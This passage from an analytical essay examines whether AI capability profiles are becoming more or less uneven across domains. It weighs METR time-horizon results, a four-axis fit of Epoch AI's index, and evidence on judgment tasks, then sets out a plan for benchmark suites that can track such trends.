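*H* is again the 50% time horizon and *t* the time the task takes a person, but the slope *β* now applies to each doubling of task length. If *β* is 0.6, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

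METR estimated both *H* and *β* where it had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed a *β* of 0.6, the average for its own tasks. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if *β* was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because human time is then only weakly related to difficulty. Video tests had this problem. On one, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on videos under 2 minutes and 67% on those of 30 to 60 minutes, so its 50% horizon would lie beyond 1,000 minutes of video, far outside the test's range.

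METR also took that range into account when calculating growth rates. It measured how long the trend in each domain took to go from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the benchmark's task lengths, or across a shorter stretch if there was less data. This limits how much results beyond the shortest or longest tasks can affect the doubling time. Many of the horizons are still extrapolations. On GPQA Diamond, task length stopped predicting success as the test saturated, so METR left out some results. This avoids mistaking a ceiling for a slowdown, but it also removes evidence about the strongest models.

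| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Based on a different method | About 20 months |

Horizons that grow at similar rates from such different levels neither converge nor diverge on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. After a year they are 800 minutes and 16 minutes. The software horizon is still 50 times longer, but the absolute gap has grown from 98 minutes to 784. Computer use also stays almost two years behind, because a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings. Self-driving falls further behind on all of these measures. Its horizon doubles 0.6 times a year, compared with three times for software,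 so the ratio between the two grows by a factor of about five each year.

The same progress can look like convergence in percentages. With a *β* of 0.6 and tasks of equal length, the rise in the OSWorld score from 12% to 66% takes about 4.4 doublings of the computer-use horizon, or 18 months at one doubling every four months. If the software horizon grows at the same pace, the ratio between the two horizons doesn't change. But scores on older mathematics and coding tests are already near their ceilings and can barely rise during those 18 months, so a chart of percentages shows computer use catching up.

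#### How reliable the comparison is

The large difference in level is the more secure finding. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's software results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. If errors of that size made the software horizon too long and the computer-use horizon too short, a measured 40-fold gap would really be about 8-fold, which is still large. But the human times for other domains are rougher than those for METR's own tasks, so the errors could be bigger.

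The growth rates are less certain. In the same reanalysis, the doubling time for software moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the slope for OSWorld is an assumption. If the true *β* were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the same rise in scores would take half as many doublings, and computer use would be falling behind. If it were 0.3, computer use would be catching up quickly. METR acknowledges that task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena, a test of using websites, could change the estimated growth rates. METR also had few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate.

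The human-time scale may be uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If computer use has a similar flat stretch, its horizon could rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 with little gain in ability, which would look like catching up, and then slow down, which would look like stagnation.

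*BRIDGE* (2026), which fitted results from several benchmarks, found a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The two findings may be compatible. Fithian also found a nearly straight line outside the flat region, and a fit over a wide range of tasks can hide a short flat stretch. But a horizon that moves through that stretch needs a separate check.

Even METR's own domain mixes different kinds of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original test had only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours, including just six of 2 to 4 hours, and most of those six came from cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained its model on such contests could therefore lengthen the model's "software" horizon without improving it much at other programming. In a January note, METR (2026) warns against reading much into small differences between models, but maintains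 that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

The unevenness that METR found in 2025 is therefore real, but the similar growth rates of computer use and software are undecided.

### A four-axis version of Epoch AI's index

Researchers outside Epoch AI extended its index in 2026 by fitting four abilities instead of one. They also treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as models. Each benchmark's score depends on a weighted sum of the four abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively.

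| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Science | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic work | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | BoolQ, OpenBookQA and other older question sets | Below people |

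If recent trends continue, the best models will match experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. In agentic work, they will pass committees of experts by mid-2027. Models would then be above every human group on three of the four axes. That could easily be taken for convergence, even though comparing models with human groups could no longer show whether science was still far ahead.

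The fit also depends on very little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without added assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required expert groups to do at least as well as less expert ones on every axis, and favoured fits in which each model improves on its predecessor. The second assumption is risky for studying trends, because if a new model has few scores in some domain, part of its apparent progress there comes from the assumption.

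Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models are still below average people in fluid intelligence but will soon pass every human group in agentic work. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, so the forecast dates are much less certain than a single trend line suggests. The forecast that models will not match experts in fluid intelligence until 2027 already looks late, because GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, though that is only one test of fluid intelligence.

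Models probably do outperform experts on the questions in those science tests. On one chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. However, the tests reward broad knowledge that few specialists have, so the result doesn't show that models are better than scientists at research.

#### What "Legacy QA" measures

The Legacy QA axis seems to reflect the age of its tests more than a distinct ability. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define it have no results for models released after mid-2024. Many of the older models already scored around 90%, and nobody had run the tests on a leading model. Humans appear to lead on this axis, but the comparison is with models that are at least two years old.

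A group of benchmarks can form its own axis if the same older models were tested on them and scores level off at similar ceilings. The fit makes this more likely because it includes a guessing floor for each benchmark but no ceiling below 100%. If faulty questions cap scores at 92%, the fit has to treat the missing 8 points as difficulty. Newer models' positions on this axis come only from the fit's assumption that they improved on their predecessors, or from inferences from other results.

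The researchers describe the human lead as a data artifact and leave the axis out of their forecasts. An analyst who included all four axes in the spread would report a lasting weakness in answering simple questions only because testers had stopped asking them. Running the old tests on current models would settle the matter cheaply.

There is better evidence that one axis isn't enough. The four-axis fit predicted held-out scores much more accurately than the single index did. But some of that improvement may come from including people in the data rather than from differences between models. People tend to do well on abstract puzzles and badly on specialist science, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can fit both well. It is still unclear whether models are becoming more even across the other three axes.

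### Checkable tasks and judgment

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide is consistent with either very fast progress or almost none.

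The longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues gave a clearer picture. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

The update also included work that a program can't check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and in another they rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at rating the arguments. METR had already begun using such tasks before the update. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of rated conceptual arguments. It also tested the model on a contest to train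 a small language model quickly, where a program can measure the result.

The claim is that models improve quickly on tasks with checkable answers and remain weak on tasks that require judgment. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is hard to provide for a task such as choosing a research direction.

#### An old gap or a growing one

New tasks can reveal a gap long after it first appeared. That is at least partly what happened with the weakness in judgment, which is real and older than the tests that drew attention to it. On its results page, METR mentions earlier research in which AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in which their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The models of a year ago were also "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, according to Newsroom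 America.

Newer models have improved at judgment too. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, though METR's staff still haven't found an AI-designed evaluation useful. The ratings show clear progress, but a count of useful evaluations would not, because it is still at its floor of zero.

It is undecided whether checkable work is pulling away from judgment. An analyst would have to compare a tenfold increase in task length with a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar, and these have no common unit. Faisal adds that there are few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. More results from old models would help, but some of those models are no longer available, which is partly why METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models when METR enlarged its suite in January.

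#### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

A related claim is that models' performance in real work is falling further behind their performance on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks that employees assign them than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

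Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

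Impossible tasks, such as those with contradictory instructions, can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a *β* of 0.6, that alone would make its horizon a fifth as long. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would be about 1/32 as long, which is nearly the whole gap for OpenAI. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Without an audit of the companies' tasks, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to impossible ones.

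Employees will also probably give a better model harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat while the model improves. This has the same effect as replacing a test with a harder one, except that there is no date on which to mark the break. The benchmark figures in the comparison are estimates converted from Epoch AI's index, and the conversion may not hold for the newest models.

Given OpenAI's own finding, models probably do perform worse on everyday research work than on METR's original tasks. The 33-fold and 41-fold differences are much less reliable, and it is unclear whether they are growing. Running several generations of models on a fixed sample of internal tasks, with the impossible ones removed, would test this directly.

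### Claims, checks and verdicts

| Claim | Deciding check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI is about equally close to human level in many domains (AI Index chart) | Highest possible score relative to people | Mostly an artifact |
| Models have improved quickly at computer use (OSWorld) | Distance from floor and ceiling | Real |
| Clock reading is a persistent weakness | Earlier results on the same test | Weakness real, persistence undecided |
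| Model rankings agree across benchmarks (Epoch AI) | Range of models and number of shared models | Real over several years, undecided among leading models |
| Claude models differ along a second dimension (Epoch AI) | Comparison with random data, handling of missing scores | Undecided |
| Computer-use horizons are far shorter than software horizons (METR) | Size of errors in human times | Real in 2025 |
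| Computer-use and software horizons grow at similar rates (METR) | Assumed slope | Undecided |
| People lead models on "Legacy QA" | Dates of the models tested | Artifact |
| Models are catching up with people in fluid intelligence and agentic work by the forecast dates | Agreement between runs | Undecided |
| Models are weaker at judgment than at checkable work (Kinniment and colleagues) | Results for older models | Real, and older than the new tasks |
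| The gap between checkable work and judgment is growing | Common unit at two dates | Undecided |
| Real work is falling further behind benchmarks (Naam) | Impossible tasks and changes in the mix of work | Undecided |

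## Building a set of tests that can show a real change

Several of the claims above are undecided because nobody collected the right data in time. For example, testers stopped running the "Legacy QA" question sets on new models, and METR can't run some old models on its new tasks. So anyone who wants to track unevenness over several years needs a plan for replacing tests before the first one reaches its ceiling.

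### A fixed list of domains

The list of domains should stay the same throughout the period the trend covers. Otherwise a domain can drop out when its test saturates, as mathematics did in Artificial Analysis' index.

Each domain also needs a written rule for which tasks belong to it. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it added 73 tasks and removed 15 without rigid selection criteria. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a different range of difficulty. A similar revision to one domain of a capability profile would make that domain seem to improve faster than the others.

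A fixed list goes out of date as models learn to do new kinds of work. When a new domain matters enough, an analyst can start a second, longer list and report results on both.

### Several levels of difficulty

Each domain should have easy, medium and hard tests from the start. If three tests have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0, 3 and 6, any model with an ability between −1.5 and 7.5 scores between 18% and 82% on at least one of them. A model halfway between two difficulties scores 82% on the easier test and 18% on the harder one, so its scores help place both tests on the same scale.

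Some researchers would start with only very hard tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and considers a benchmark already obsolete if the top model starts at 80%. It also cites Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, for the idea of questions so hard that even a model three times better would score zero.

That advice makes a single test last longer, but a profile built only from very hard tests would miss most of the progress at first. With a slope of 1, raising a score from 0.1% to 1% takes as large a gain in ability as raising it from 50% to 91%. A very hard test is useful as the top level of a domain, with easier tests below it.

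Human working time is a poor guide for spacing the difficulty levels. Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so tests with tasks of 3, 10 and 30 minutes would be close to a single level. Very long tasks may have a similar problem. Cotra suggests that many software projects that take months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks, and a model that can do those tasks might manage the whole project. It is safer to set the levels using the results of models that differ widely in ability.

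### The same replacement rule for every domain

The analyst who put four versions of Artificial Analysis' index on one scale also proposed three rules for maintaining such an index. At least three tests should be above the level of the best available models. No test should carry more than 40% of the weight. Testers should replace any test that they expect to saturate within six months, where saturation means that top models score above 90%.

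These rules are sensible for an overall index but don't protect each domain.

| Rule for the whole index | How a single domain can still fail | Version for each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests harder than the frontier | All three could be coding tests | The best model scores below 50% on at least one test in the domain |
| No test above 40% of the weight | A domain's only test could have 10% of the total weight | No test above 40% of the domain's score, which requires at least three tests |
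| Replacement six months before saturation | Models may improve much faster in one domain than on average | A forecast based on progress in that domain |

The last column requires only one hard test per domain. Requiring three would be unrealistic, because eight domains would need 24 hard tests and in August 2026 the analyst counted only two in the whole index. The rules also don't cover floors. Three tests with difficulty above the frontier could all have scores near zero, so each domain also needs a test in the middle of the range.

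The six-month rule is only as reliable as the forecast it uses. The analyst used two rates of progress, 302 and 519 points a year. A test that will saturate after the frontier rises another 200 points has about eight months left at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one, so whether to replace it now depends on which rate is used.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) argues for flexible criteria that develop through precedent, like case law, rather than rigid rules, partly because a test can lose its relevance before models reach its ceiling. Flexible criteria are reasonable for deciding whether a single test is still useful. But when the aim is to compare domains, discretion lets testers replace tests sooner in the domains they pay most attention to. A workable compromise is to use a fixed rule for when to add a harder test and discretion over when to remove an old one.

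Using the same replacement rule in every domain doesn't prevent the artifact by itself. In the earlier example, the gap changed sign even though both domains followed the same 95% rule. Replacing every domain's test on the same day would leave one break in the series instead of several, but it would discard tests that are still good in the slower domains.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's design include criteria for revising or retiring it. They also recommend making tests precise enough to separate the best models, publishing confidence intervals, and refreshing questions regularly, for example by rotating hidden subsets. For tracking a trend, a refreshed test is a new test even if it keeps its name, so it needs the same checks as a replacement.

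The study also found that changing a test's format is unlikely to make it last longer. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to hold up better. The study gives ARC-AGI as an example, though scores on the first version of that test have since reached the ceiling.

### An overlap panel

When a new test replaces an old one, a fixed panel of older models should take both. The panel has to include both weak and strong models, because a change of test can affect them differently. In METR's January revision, GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on the new suite than on the old one, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter. A conversion factor based only on GPT-5 would therefore be more than three and a half times as large as one based only on GPT-4. Some of this difference is chance, since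 the confidence intervals are wide, but a panel of similar models couldn't have shown whether the new suite widens the gap between weak and strong models.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. METR had changed its testing software as well as its tasks, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, a difference well within the margin of error. From this, METR concluded that the new tasks and chance explained most of the changes in its estimates.

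Panels are hard to maintain because developers withdraw old models. This is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out others, such as GPT-2, because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools, and some because they were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch requires 23 to 31 models, well above METR's 14.

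METR ran two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before those models went out of service. Other testers could also run draft tests on any model that is about to be retired. Open-weights models are the safest choices for the panel, because testers can keep their own copies. When a panel model starts scoring near zero on the newest tests, testers should add a stronger model before removing the weaker one.

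### Retired tests and question-level results

Retired tests should stay in the record, and new models should still answer at least a sample of the old questions. Without those results, nobody can tell whether an old weakness has disappeared. The record is much more useful if it shows which questions each model got right, not just the totals.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for publishing such data in *Position*. A rising average could come from better models, leaked questions or a test that has become too easy, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which. To illustrate, they measured how well each question's results agreed with results on the rest of its benchmark. On some MMLU questions, models that did better on the rest of the test did worse, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key. MMLU-Pro had far fewer such questions, but many of its questions had become easy. The difficulties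 on the two tests aren't comparable, though, because different models took them, a problem that an overlap panel would have solved.

Question-level data can also show whether a test measures the ability it is named for. On a set of 1,000 simple deduction questions about which animals fear which, the results formed three clusters that largely matched the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse". Scores may therefore have depended partly on which animals a model tended to name. On MMLU-Pro, the main differences between models seemed to follow types of reasoning more than school subjects, so a domain called "physics" may mix several abilities. Jiang and colleagues treat the MMLU-Pro finding as descriptive, not definitive.

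The main objection is that published questions leak into training data. The paper argues that secrecy widens the gap between those who own the data and everyone else, and that open records help researchers detect leaks. This argument is convincing for retired tests but weaker for tests still in use, because detecting a leak doesn't repair the test. While a test is in use, testers could publish a table showing which numbered questions each model got right, then release the text of the questions when they retire the test. The table is enough to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, and the error in the gap between two models' scores.

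#### What WILD makes possible

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called WILD by running 65 models on all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks with the same software. They then used these complete records to fit an item response model with a general ability and a few narrower ones.

To test the method, they repeatedly set aside ten models and tried to predict those models' scores from a few answers. The method chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, it predicted scores on 112 tasks that the model hadn't attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. When the method also considered how much text each question required models to process, the total fell from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000. Choosing only the questions that required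 the least text didn't work, because they weren't informative enough.

This could make it affordable to keep running retired tests on new models, but the predictions are too imprecise to measure a profile. If the errors in two domains are independent and average 7 points each, the error in the gap between the two scores averages about 10 points. The predictions are also based on patterns among earlier models, so they may miss a new model's unusual strength or weakness, which is what a study of jaggedness is meant to detect.

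WILD consists mainly of short tasks with clear answers, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models. A small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no significant loss of accuracy when the model used reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues had to drop questions that the models in the fitting data all got right or all got wrong. A permanent record should keep the questions that no model has solved.

### Paying for it

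Long tasks are expensive mainly because people have to be timed doing them too. METR's old suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 6 of them. The new suite has 31 such tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5. One successful attempt at each of the other 26 would take at least 208 hours of skilled work in total, and failed attempts would add to that.

Sparse human data distort a comparison between domains more than a trend within one. In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, counting failed human attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, but the doubling time barely changed. If testers counted failures in one domain but not in another, the ratio between the domains' horizons would change by about that much. Timing a few tasks in every domain, with the same rules for choosing people and counting failures, is therefore probably more useful than timing one domain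 thoroughly.

Domains where models are weak often have few good tests, and the cost of new ones depends on the kind of work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write and check questions of easy to medium difficulty. This makes tests easier to build in domains where models still fail such questions. For tasks that require judgment, grading is often the expensive part. AI can't yet take over the design work. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

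On a small budget, tracking four domains with three tests each and an overlap panel is probably better than tracking twelve domains with one test each. The smaller set covers less, and the result depends on which domains are chosen, but its trend can remain valid when a test is replaced. A domain with only one test can still appear in the profile, as long as the spread is also reported without that domain.

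### A reporting template

A report on unevenness should give the share of tests at their ceiling in each domain, the spread in two units, and the result with and without replaced tests. It should also state the margin of error and how many models were run on both versions of each test.

The table shows the main lines filled in for two hypothetical models, one earlier and one later. Between them, ability rises from 3 to 4.5 in mathematics and from 0 to 1 in visual reasoning. The old maths test and the visual test have a difficulty of 0, the new maths test has a difficulty of 3, and all the slopes are 1. A test counts as at its ceiling here if the model scores above 90%.

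| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in points, old maths test for both models | 45 | 26 |
| Gap in points, new maths test for both models | 0 | 9 |
| Gap in points, old test for the earlier model and new test for the later one | 45 | 9 |
| Gap in log-odds, old maths test for both models | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Gap in log-odds, new maths test for both models | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maths tests at their ceiling | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
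| Visual tests at their ceiling | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Mathematics has pulled further ahead, since the log-odds gap grows by 0.5 on either maths test. The first line shows the opposite because the earlier model is already at the ceiling of the old maths test. The third line, which is what a chart shows if it always uses the current test, suggests strong convergence.
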